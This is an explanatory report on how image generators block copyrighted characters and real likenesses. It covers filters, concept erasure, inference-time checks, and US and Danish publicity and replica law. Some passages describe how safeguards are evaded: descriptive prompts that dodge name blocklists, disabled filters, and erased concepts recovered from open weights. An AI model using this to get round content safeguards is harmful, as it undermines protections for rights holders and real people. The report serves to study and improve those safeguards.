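The picture check did better in both modes, but the two checks made largely different mistakes. If their misses were unrelated, 2.9% of violations would get past both checks in standard mode and 12.1% in thinking mode, which is close to the measured figures. This difference in mistakes is good evidence for running both checks.

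In thinking mode, the model reasons before it generates a picture, and OpenAI says it often turns a harmful request into a safe picture. Of the pictures made in this mode, 6.7% broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The prompt check caught fewer than half of the remaining violations, probably because they came from prompts that looked more innocent.

In the next version, a language model does the first check of the prompt, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. OpenAI tested two image models with these safeguards in place. Hostile prompts led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen 1.09% of the time with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41% of the time with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Neither rate is statistically significantly different from version 2.0's 1.64%. The card breaks the results into nine categories, including violence, sexual content and political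 material, none of which covers copyrighted characters. Neither card gives the rate at which the filters block harmless requests, so we cannot place OpenAI's products in the table of false-alarm rates.

Google does not explain in its Imagen guidelines how its filters for celebrities and third-party content work. Outside pressure seems to have shaped what it blocks. GizChina's *No more Disney characters with Gemini, Nano Banana has new filters* reports that Gemini began refusing requests for Mickey Mouse, Iron Man and Yoda after Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues found that Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused superhero prompts more than three times as often as prompts in any other category. Disney's complaint may have contributed, but the category also includes DC's heroes, which Disney doesn't own.

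Amazon does not document whether its filters recognise characters, but the refusals in the Sony AI test suggest that some of them do. Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 both refused more than half of the superhero prompts.

### Characters, permissions and faces a filter cannot know

A detector recognises only what its training or a reference collection has covered. Obscure characters are harder to catch, though generators also draw them less often. But a generator may still draw characters that the detector doesn't cover, such as those from an anime released after the detector was trained. Reference pictures, which AMCR requires, can fill such gaps if owners supply them. The provider then has to maintain a list again, but one entry can cover every wording of a request for that character.

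Even perfect recognition would not settle whether a picture is allowed. The same drawing of Batman might be a parody, an illustration for a film review, or the work of an artist at the company that owns the character. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect common-sense resemblance and ignore legal questions such as fair use. A provider can exempt the accounts of licensed users. Parody is harder to exempt because it often depends on a caption or context that the user adds after downloading the picture.

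Checking also takes time and money, as GPT-4V's timings in the Princeton study suggest, but newer detectors don't have to be huge. Hoag and colleagues chose one that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and it matched or beat a related model with 235 billion. A provider could also run a small classifier on every picture and use the larger model only for suspicious ones.

A vision-language model may recognise a film star because its training included many captioned photographs of her, but it cannot name someone who is not famous. Protecting private people therefore requires face matching, in which software turns each face into a vector and compares it with the vectors of people who have registered. OpenAI's newest card does not mention face matching. People who wanted protection would first have to give the company a record of their faces, and a large register would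 produce accidental matches. If two strangers' faces matched once in a million comparisons, an invented face checked against ten million registered people would match about ten of them.

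## Removing a character or a face from the model

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, usually by briefly retraining it, whereas a filter leaves the generator able to draw Mario and tries to stop the picture from reaching the user. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which researchers still use as a baseline. ESD requires only the character's name and no pictures.

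### Training a model to avoid a name

The developer starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, while training changes the weights $\theta$ of the other. Each round has four steps:

1. The copy in training begins a picture from the name and stops partway, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the name as its prompt and once with an empty prompt.
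3. The training program combines the two estimates into a target.
4. It adjusts $\theta$ so that the copy in training, when given the name, produces an estimate closer to the target.

The target is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} = \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

Here $c$ is the encoded name, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $t$ is the step, $\varepsilon_{\theta^*}$ is the frozen copy's noise estimate, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the quantity that training reduces as the average of

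$$\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The bracket in the target is the direction in which the name pushes the picture. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this direction, and ESD trains the model to subtract it. Suppose that $\eta$ is 1 and that training leaves the response to the empty prompt unchanged. If a user then types the name and the program exaggerates the prompt's influence by the usual factor $w$, the estimate becomes

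$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - w\,[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

After erasure, the character's name steers the picture away from the character as strongly as it used to steer towards it. A negative prompt has a similar effect, but the provider has to supply one for every picture, whereas erasure stores the effect in the model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues needed only 1,000 rounds of training to do this.

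### An erasure that depends on the name

These formulas describe the character only by $c$, the name, and do not specify how the model should respond to "videogame, plumber". Training may still affect the response to that prompt, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt and some descriptions have encodings close to the name's. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes ESD for removing one specific concept without considering related ones.

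What the erasure removes depends partly on which weights the developer retrains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's words influence the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared if the prompt mentioned him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. Another version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which affect the picture whatever the prompt contains. It also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can produce from prompts that never mention it.

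A narrow erasure of Mario may miss prompts that produce him without using his name, and a broad one may degrade images of other moustached men in overalls. An erasure that works only when the prompt contains the name is in effect a token-level safeguard, even though it changes the model.

### Mario after erasure

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tried to make erasure less dependent on a single wording. They trained with varied prompts, such as "a photo of Mario fighting". Each prompt has a partner in which a neutral term replaces the name and everything else stays the same. If $k$ is the shared context, $e$ the name and $a$ the neutral term, training reduces

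$$\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(k+e) - \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(k+a) \rVert^2$$

The plus signs mean the words appear together in one prompt. Because the context is the same on both sides, the model should learn to change the character and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

The researchers added this training to five existing erasure methods, with 20 sets of prompts for four of them. The fifth, UCE, edits the cross-attention weights directly, so they used an adapted version with five sets. They then generated 1,000 pictures from five levels of prompts. Four levels name Mario, in scenes of increasing complexity, and the fifth describes him without naming him. A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference picture of Mario and scored the resemblance from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

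On average, varied prompts lowered the score from 12.70 to 8.60 for a method called AP and from 11.03 to 6.00 for one called AGE. However, about three-quarters of each improvement came from the prompts that named Mario. The results look different if we average the four named levels and keep the description separate:

| Erasure method | Named, original training | Named, varied training | Description, original training | Description, varied training |
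|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8.2 | 2.1 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| UCE | 7.7 | 12.1 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| AP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 9.9 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The original ESD and UCE methods nearly removed Mario from pictures when the prompt named him, but pictures made from the description still strongly resembled him. This is consistent with a safeguard that mainly affects the name. Varied training improved the description score for AP and AGE and worsened it for the other three methods.

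This is probably because the prompts varied only in the words around the name. They put Mario in many scenes, but the training did not target the model's response to a moustache, a red cap and overalls. UCE may also have a more specific problem. The adapted method mixes the encoding of "Mario" with those of related words, including "plumber", and also trains the model to preserve its response to those words. It therefore preserves the response to "plumber", one of the words that He and colleagues used to produce Mario.

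ACE's score of 1.4 shows that erasure can work even when the prompt doesn't name the character, at least in this case. But the test used only one character and one description. That description mentions Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, the setting of the games, and a blocklist could catch either term. Pham and colleagues also give no score for the unmodified model, so we cannot tell how much each method reduced the resemblance to the character.

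### Damage to other characters and people

After erasing Mario, the researchers also had each model generate ten other characters, including Batman, Mickey Mouse and Sonic, to measure what it could still draw. With the original methods, the resemblance scores for these characters were 95 for UCE, 89 for ACE and between 71 and 74 for the other three. Varied training raised all five scores slightly. UCE preserved the other characters best but was the worst at removing Mario when the prompt only described him, while ACE did well on both.

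Erasure damaged real people's likenesses much more when Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once and then tested fifteen others. Those fifteen, who should have stayed in the model, scored only 15 with AP and 32 with ESD. Varied training raised these scores to 51 and 46, while the scores for the erased celebrities fell by more than half. With UCE, however, varied training lowered the score for the fifteen from 31 to 24.

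Much of the damage comes from erasing many people at once. When the researchers used ESD to erase only the actor Henry Cavill, the score for other celebrities was 80. A provider that used erasure to protect thousands of people would be going far beyond what these tests covered.

Even one erasure can do serious harm in models that work in very few steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied generators that developers have trained to make a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. They removed Angelina Jolie from one such model, then used a celebrity detector to count how often it recognised her and other celebrities in the model's pictures:

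| Method | Jolie recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| ESD-x | 0% | 20.3% |
| ESD-u | 0% | 2.3% |
| CePU | 0% | 55.1% |

CePU, the researchers' own method, trains on pairs of pictures with the same layout, one showing the unwanted person and one showing someone else. The model learns to prefer the second picture when prompted for the unwanted person. A further training term keeps its behaviour on other prompts close to the original model's.

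This worked less well on a second model, where the detector still recognised Jolie in 18.8% of pictures and its recognition of other celebrities fell from 69.1% to 49.6%. Patel and colleagues targeted two actors and used four-step generation, so the results are weak evidence of how ESD affects faces in slower models. They do show that counting successful removals is not enough, because all three methods in the table score perfectly on that measure.

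Erasing one face seems to affect other faces more than erasing one cartoon character affects other characters, perhaps because faces share most of their features. This similarity also gives real people some protection, since ordinary descriptions seldom produced a particular celebrity in Sony AI's test. After an erasure tied to the name, a description that omits the name may therefore be less likely to produce an actor than Mario.

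### Replacing the character during generation

If erasing a character damages other characters, a provider can leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene only when a prompt asks for that character. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the protected character with another figure, so someone who asks for Snoopy in a garden should get a different figure in the same garden.

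Finding a substitute is harder for characters than for ordinary things. A developer who wants to remove "grumpy cat" can replace it with "cat", but many characters have no such general category. The researchers instead train a new artificial word, $v$, whose encoding produces a suitable stand-in. They choose $v$ to minimise

$$\alpha L_S + \beta L_D$$

$L_S$ is the squared difference between the coarse outlines of the pictures the model predicts for the character and for the stand-in. $L_D$ is the negative of the error the model makes when it uses $v$ to reconstruct details of a real picture of the character. Minimising the sum makes the details different but keeps the outlines similar, which helps the stand-in fit the scene. The balance between the two terms depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

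The software first uses the original prompt to establish the image's layout. Once the coarse structure settles, it replaces the encoding of the character's name with that of the stand-in. Swapping them at the first step instead removed characters slightly more often but changed the rest of the picture much more.

Li and colleagues tested 80 animation characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 pictures for each. One vision-language model recognised the character in 66.9% of the original pictures and 6.0% of the altered ones. A second model's recognition rate fell from 64.7% to 4.0%. With negative prompts, the two models' rates were 11.1% and 11.5%. The method also worked on Z-Image, a recent generator with a different design, where the rates were 7.9% and 7.1%.

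The software swaps in the stand-in, which takes the place of a refusal, only when a prompt contains a term from a prepared list of names. An indirect prompt with no listed term would go through unchanged, and the paper reports no separate test of such prompts. A language model could identify the character first, but the software would still have to select the words to replace. A description uses many words to convey the character, and some of them may also describe things the user wants to keep.

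For prompts unrelated to the characters, standard measures of picture quality and of how well pictures matched the prompt changed little. Prompts for similar characters would be a stronger test, because a prompt about a bus should not trigger the software's intervention. The researchers did not report whether removing one cartoon mouse affects the model's ability to draw another.

Their stand-ins can also improve erasure in the model's weights. When they retrained a model with ESD-u to draw the learned stand-in, recognition fell to 13.6%, compared with 36.0% for a general substitute such as "toy". But with another method, MACE, the learned stand-in raised recognition from 9.0% to 17.5%.

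### Checking a half-formed picture

Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, decide when to intervene by looking at the picture as it forms. A generator's output at any step implies a rough guess at the finished picture. In their main character test they used Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching model, for which the guess is

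$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - t\,v$$

Here $z_t$ is the current noisy latent, $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and $v$ is the model's estimate of the direction from the picture to the noise. Subtracting the remaining noise from $z_t$ gives $\hat{z}_0$, a guess at the finished picture. Early guesses are blurry but already show the general content.

The software decodes this guess and uses CLIP to compare it with a list of forbidden names. If $q$ is the guess's encoding and $e_j$ the encoding of the $j$-th name, it calculates

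$$L = \sum_j \max\big(0,\ \cos(q,e_j)-\tau\big)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.19. If no similarity exceeds it, $L$ is zero and generation continues as usual. Otherwise, the software adjusts the encoded prompt to reduce $L$ and restarts from the same noise. It repeats this for up to three rounds in the medium setting or five in the high setting.

Although the list contains names, the software compares them with the picture and not with the user's words. This makes it a concept-level safeguard. The researchers tested ten characters, including Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Pikachu, with prompts that named them and descriptions that did not, such as a famous mouse from an old American animation. GPT-4o mini judged whether each picture showed the character:

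| Safeguard | Forbidden character recognised | Other characters recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Prompt rewriting by GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 63.7% |
| Picture check, medium | 4.0% | 80.1% |
| Picture check, high | 0.0% | 79.8% |

The researchers pooled named and name-free prompts, so most of these figures don't show how well the safeguards handled descriptions. The zero is an exception, because an average of zero means that neither kind of prompt succeeded. But the judge was instructed to answer no when uncertain, so it may have missed some doubtful likenesses.

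Prompt rewriting did much better here than in the Princeton study, where it cut the count by about half. One reason may be that the rewriter was told which character to avoid. But prompt rewriting also damaged requests for other characters considerably more than the picture check did.

The main test forbade only one character per run, but a studio's catalogue would contain hundreds. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding Mickey Mouse and Elsa to a list that already forbade nudity did not reduce general picture quality. Adding Picasso's style did reduce it, and the measured distance from real photographs rose from 12.8 to 27.2. The test was too small to show the effect of a list of hundreds.

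Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some indirect prompts and suppress harmless content. It checks for violations only in the first 10 of 28 steps, so a character who becomes recognisable later can go undetected. It also inherits CLIP's mistakes. When it intervenes, it steers the picture away from the forbidden name without directly preserving the rest of the user's request, so the result may be an abstract texture or an unrelated object.

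Most users should not notice a delay from the safeguard. In a test of nudity filtering, ordinary prompts took about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, regardless of how many adjustments the researchers allowed. Prompts that triggered the safeguard could take about seven seconds.

### When anyone can download the weights

A company can require every request to pass through these checks only if it keeps the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model with software they control and leave out the name list, the stand-in or the check on the picture as it forms. Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily disable the filter for sexual images that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion.

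Erasure has an advantage here because the change is made in the weights and is distributed with them. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues argued that users could not circumvent it even with full access to the model, but researchers have since often recovered erased concepts. The underlying difficulty is that anyone who has the weights can alter them, just as the developer did.

A developer cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If it erases a character from version two, users who want that character can keep using version one. Erasure can still prevent people who use the new version as supplied from generating the character by accident, but it cannot stop someone determined to generate it.

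### Training without the pictures

A developer could avoid erasure by leaving the character out of the training pictures. Removing the pictures after training means retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 hours of processor time. On 4,703 test prompts, the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

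Filters also miss material. *Opt-In Art* (2024) aimed to train a model on photographs but no art, so it removed photographs whose captions or contents suggested art from the collection. Before filtering, 315 of 10,000 pictures contained artwork, such as a tapestry or sculpture in the background. Afterwards, 72 still did. At that rate, a collection of ten million photographs would include about 72,000 containing art.

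CommonCanvas, a family of models from 2023, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse under certain conditions. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers had about 70 million such pictures, less than 3% of the size of LAION, and used AI to write the missing captions. People rated the largest model's pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2. Openly licensed pictures can therefore be enough to train a competent generator, at least by the standards of that time.

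*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, although it describes the model's training collection as free of copyrighted imagery of Marvel, Disney and Lucasfilm characters. Yet the paper also prints one picture of Spider-Man and one of Mickey Mouse that it labels as a "dataset instance".

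This is probably because people photograph costumes, toys and statues. A photographer can license a picture of someone dressed as Spider-Man without owning any rights in Spider-Man, so a model trained only on licensed photographs can still learn what the character looks like. To exclude him, the developer would have to examine the contents of every picture, and the detectors that could do this make the mistakes described above.

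The paper's examples show that such pictures are possible but don't measure how common they are. Both Spider-Man prompts name the character. The guidance strengths were also high, from 10 to 20, which may have made characters appear more often than they would at weaker settings.

If a developer managed to remove every picture of Mario from the training data, the prompt "videogame, plumber" should produce him far less often, because training would not have made his face and clothes more likely than any other plumber's. Removing every picture would therefore help most with accidental copies, where a few general words lead to one specific picture.

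A long description could still produce something close to the removed character. A generator that can draw caps, moustaches, gloves and overalls can combine them, and someone who specifies every colour and proportion supplies much of the design in the prompt. Long descriptions would probably work best for characters with distinctive costumes, such as Wonder Woman. They should work less well for Pikachu, since many different creatures fit the words "yellow", "red cheeks" and "zigzag tail", and worst for a real face. If the match were close, independent creation might be a defence to a claim of copying.

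Researchers could measure the effect by training two models on the same pictures, but with all traces of the character removed from one set, and giving both models the same descriptions. Comparing the results would show how much of the likeness came from the training pictures and how much from the user's words.

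## Real people's likeness when neither name nor photograph is used

Words can specify a costume almost completely but a face only vaguely. Suppose a prompt specifies ten features of a face, such as the shape of the nose, and each feature has four equally common variants. The description then fits one person in $4^{10}$, or about a million, so it matches nearly 8,000 people alive today. Adding that the person is a film star rules out almost all of them without giving any more detail about the face.

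Descriptions of real people therefore often rely on a role, a setting, a hairstyle or a voice. Sony AI's test suggested that descriptions made up mostly of physical features seldom work. US courts have dealt with this kind of evidence since the 1970s, in disputes over advertisements that evoked a famous person without naming them or showing their face.

### Testing whether a model has memorised a face

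A generator is much more likely to draw a particular person if it memorised that person's face in training. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data to check, and people who worry about their likeness may not want to upload a photograph. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works without the training data or a photograph, using only a name and the pictures the model makes from it.

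The idea is that a model that has memorised a face will draw roughly the same person each time, while a model that hasn't will invent someone plausible, and the invented faces will vary. The researchers generated four pictures per name and used face-recognition software to turn each face into a vector $e_i$ of length 1. If $\bar e$ is the average of the four vectors, the spread of the faces is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2 = \frac{3}{4}(1-\bar c)$$

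Here $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures. Four identical faces give a $\delta$ of 0, and four unrelated faces give about 0.75. A second score compares each name's average face with those of all the other names. Unfamiliar names that suggest the same sex and ethnicity tend to produce the same generic face, so a close match with another name suggests that the model invented the face.

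Alper and colleagues tried this on 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from global stars to people hardly anyone looks up. Each real name had an altered partner, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The researchers then tested how well the two scores together predicted the resemblance between the generated faces and the person's real photograph, and how well they could tell real names from altered ones:

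| Model | Variation in resemblance explained | Real and altered names told apart | Same, more famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 58% | 79% | 90% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 72% | 78% |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 75% | 83% |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 75% | 79% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last two columns. Scores for all names should be well below 100%, because a model that never learned an obscure person's face should respond to the real name much as it does to the altered one. The test works less well on the other three models, probably because their pictures vary less in general. If a model draws nearly the same face four times for any name, consistency does little to show whether it learned a particular person's face.

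Alper and colleagues also asked people to rate the resemblance between 100 celebrities and Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of them. The ratings correlated moderately with the software's measure of resemblance (0.56), but the correlation was much higher for White celebrities (0.74) than for Asian ones (0.36), and higher for men than for women. An audit based on this software could therefore miss likenesses of people in some groups that human viewers would notice. The full set of 1,269 people is about three-quarters White. The researchers also warn against treating the result for any single name as conclusive.

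The study used names in every prompt, so it does not measure how well descriptions produce a likeness. A model might fail to produce a person's face from their name because its training captions omitted the name, even though its training data included pictures of that person. A description could then produce the face when the name does not. Researchers could adapt the test by replacing each name with a description and checking whether the generated pictures consistently show the same face. They would still need a photograph or a human judge to determine whose face it was, or whether it was only the model's usual face for a middle-aged man in a suit.

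### A racing car, a catchphrase, a voice and a robot

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), the plaintiff was Lothar Motschenbacher, a racing driver who decorated his cars with a narrow white pinstripe and an oval background for the number. A television advertisement for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of several racing cars, with his in the foreground. He was at the wheel, but his face was not visible. The advertisement's makers changed his number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand's name, but kept the pinstripe, the oval and the red paint.

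The trial court dismissed the case because nobody could identify the driver from his features. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Some viewers had recognised the car from its markings and inferred who was driving, and the court thought California's common law (law made by judges) protected his identity against that use. The ruling allowed his case to go to trial but did not decide whether he should win.

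Johnny Carson hosted *The Tonight Show*, which opened each night with the words "Here's Johnny". A Michigan company used the phrase to name its portable toilets, and its founder admitted he chose it because people associated it with Carson. In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), the Sixth Circuit rejected Carson's unfair competition claim because customers were unlikely to think he was involved. It also rejected his privacy claim but upheld his right of publicity claim.

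The majority added that the company could have called its product "John William Carson Portable Toilet" without violating this right, because the full name would not have evoked the entertainer. A name blocklist would get both cases wrong by blocking the full name and allowing the catchphrase.

Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. When she declined, the agency, which had permission to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit found that California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because it covered a person's actual voice and the commercial used another singer's, but her common-law claim succeeded. The court limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a well-known professional singer's distinctive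 voice to sell something. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

*White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992) went furthest in protecting a person who was neither named nor photographed. Samsung's magazine advertisement for video recorders showed the game show *Wheel of Fortune* as it might look in 2012, with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery in place of its hostess, Vanna White. The Ninth Circuit held that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the California statute. However, it let her common-law publicity claim go to trial, because the wig, pose and set together left little doubt about whom Samsung meant. It also revived a federal claim that the advertisement falsely suggested her endorsement. A jury awarded her $403,000.

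Judge Alex Kozinski objected when the full court declined to rehear the case. He thought the panel had turned a right against the use of someone's name or likeness into a right against reminding people of her. He argued that the set of *Wheel of Fortune* was most of what identified White in the advertisement, and that without it the robot was only a robot in a wig. He wrote that overprotecting intellectual property "is as harmful as underprotecting it." He thought such a broad right would take common cultural references away from later artists, leave no room for parody, and let performers interfere with the rights of whoever owned the show.

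His last point came up in a real case, *Wendt v. Host International* (1997). Host had a licence from Paramount to decorate airport bars like the one in the sitcom *Cheers*, and installed two robots based on regular customers from the show. The actors who played those customers sued, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case to a jury to decide whether the robots resembled the actors themselves. A licence for a character does not necessarily cover the actor's face, which is presumably why Disney's agreement with OpenAI excluded actors' likenesses.

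Kozinski's objection is strongest for broad role descriptions. A prompt for a hostess turning letters on a game show describes a job many women could have, and treating every such picture as White's property would give her control of an occupation. The objection is weaker if the generator adds her face.

### A generated picture that viewers take for an actor

A user might describe a weary detective with a certain haircut and coat and get back a realistic image of a man whom many viewers take for a well-known actor. The prompt contains no name, and the image contains no photograph of the actor.

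In California, a common-law claim requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for their own advantage, without consent, and caused harm. The actor would first need evidence that people recognise him. Motschenbacher had evidence that viewers had recognised his car, but no court has set a minimum percentage of people who must recognise the plaintiff. The state's statute is narrower and covers only name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. A realistic face fits the word "likeness" far better than Samsung's robot did.

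If the user keeps the picture or puts it on a friend's birthday card, the actor has little basis for a claim. If a mattress company uses it in an advertisement, the company is in much the same position as Ford's agency, and it is no defense that the prompt never mentioned the actor. The company may not have written the prompt, but publicity law is mainly concerned with whoever exploited the identity. The generator's provider also earns money from the picture, usually through a subscription, but it did not choose the actor or the advertisement. None of the cases above involved a business in that position.

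California's statute applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses a likeness, so an advertiser who did not notice the resemblance has a defence, at least until the actor complains. California courts have not accepted an honest mistake as a defence under the common law, but proof of intent makes it easier to show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity. In *Midler*, the agency's instructions to the singer provided that proof. A generator's record of prompts could serve the same purpose. Ten successive prompts that adjust the jaw, the hair and the accent until the result resembles the actor would be stronger evidence of intent than one request for a weary detective.

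An invented face may resemble a real person the user has never heard of, since with billions of people in the world, most invented faces will look like someone. A coincidental resemblance should not be enough for a legal claim, because the user has not used that person's identity. A federal court in Illinois reasoned this way about names in 1982, when a woodcarver called T.J. Hooker sued over the television police drama *T.J. Hooker*. The court dismissed his claim because sharing a name with a fictional policeman did not mean that the producers had exploited him. A private person would have a much stronger case if the user had tried to copy her, but she would need witnesses who know her, because strangers might not recognise her.

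Courts have also ruled on real lookalikes. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York judge stopped an advertisement featuring a secretary who closely resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The secretary had a right to use her own face, but Dior had hired her to make readers think of Onassis. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a federal judge ruled for Woody Allen against a video rental chain that had used his double, because customers might think Allen endorsed the chain. The order still allowed the double to appear in advertisements that made clear he was not Allen. A generated face belongs to no lookalike with a competing interest in using it, so an advertiser who could easily generate a different one has less excuse for keeping the resemblance.

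### The "Sky" voice

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson then disclosed that he had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied that it imitated hers.

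OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson. The Washington Post supported this account with documents and recordings, and reported that the casting call had not specified a voice like Johansson's. NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other voices were, but the laboratory's models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer.

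OpenAI's approaches to Johansson and Altman's "her" post resemble the evidence in *Midler*, where the agency tried to hire the star before it hired a substitute. But the agency told the substitute to copy Midler, whereas Sky's actress apparently spoke in her own voice. Altman's post could also have created an association with Johansson that the voice alone would not have, much as the game-show set did for Samsung's robot. No court decided which of these facts mattered, so the dispute doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. It does show that an unnamed resemblance can force a company to withdraw a product.

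The measurements also show that such a judgement would be hard to automate. A filter with a threshold low enough to flag Sky as Johansson would also flag it as at least two other actresses, and might reject the natural voice of someone who had never imitated any of them.

### Newer laws on digital replicas

The protection that Midler and White relied on does not exist everywhere. Most US states have some form of right of publicity, but not all do, as Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, notes in a discussion of Sora. Since 2020 several legislatures have passed or proposed rules for realistic digital copies of people. These are the main ones, with the older California rules for comparison:

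| Law | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California common law | Whether the use evokes the person's identity | In force |
| California's publicity statute | Name, actual voice, signature, photograph or likeness | In force |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, photograph or likeness; for voices, whether the person is readily identifiable | In force since July 2024 |
| California's law on replicas of the dead | Highly realistic and readily identifiable voice or visual likeness | In force since January 2025 |
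| New York's law on replicas of dead performers | As passed, whether a reasonable observer would take it for the performer | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 |
| US NO FAKES Act | Voice and visual likeness | Bill, apparently not yet law |
| Denmark's likeness bill | Realistic imitation of appearance or voice | Bill, not yet in force |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) extended the state's existing protection to voices, including simulated ones. An imitator like the one in *Midler* would therefore fall under the statute itself. The act also makes people who distribute software liable if its primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. An app that exists to clone singers' voices fits this description. A general image generator probably does not, even if it sometimes draws a country singer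 from a description, because most of its output doesn't copy anyone.

California's replica law covers unauthorised copies of dead people in films, recordings and similar works, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. A separate state law protects living performers by invalidating vague contract clauses that let an employer replace their work with a replica. New York has a similar contract rule.

New York's original replica law let producers avoid liability in some cases with a conspicuous disclaimer. An amendment signed in December 2025 strengthened the requirement for consent from a dead person's heirs. The state also requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", defined as generated figures who are not recognisable as any real performer. Whether an advertiser who generates an actor from a description needs a disclosure or a real performer's permission therefore depends on whether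 viewers would recognise the figure as that performer.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give everyone in the United States a right in their "voice and visual likeness" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2025, used the same "readily identifiable" test as California and covered tools only if they were primarily designed to copy specifically identified people. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce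 it.

Denmark chose to protect likenesses through copyright law, although a face is not a creative work. Dennemeyer, an intellectual-property firm, translates the 2025 draft as covering realistic digital imitations of someone's "personal, physical characteristics", such as appearance and voice. Sharing such an imitation publicly would require consent until 50 years after the person's death. Mondaq explains that the draft did not stop people from making or showing one in private. It would therefore regulate the sharing of a picture more than the prompt or the generator. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes how the law would work with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms must deal with reports of illegal content.

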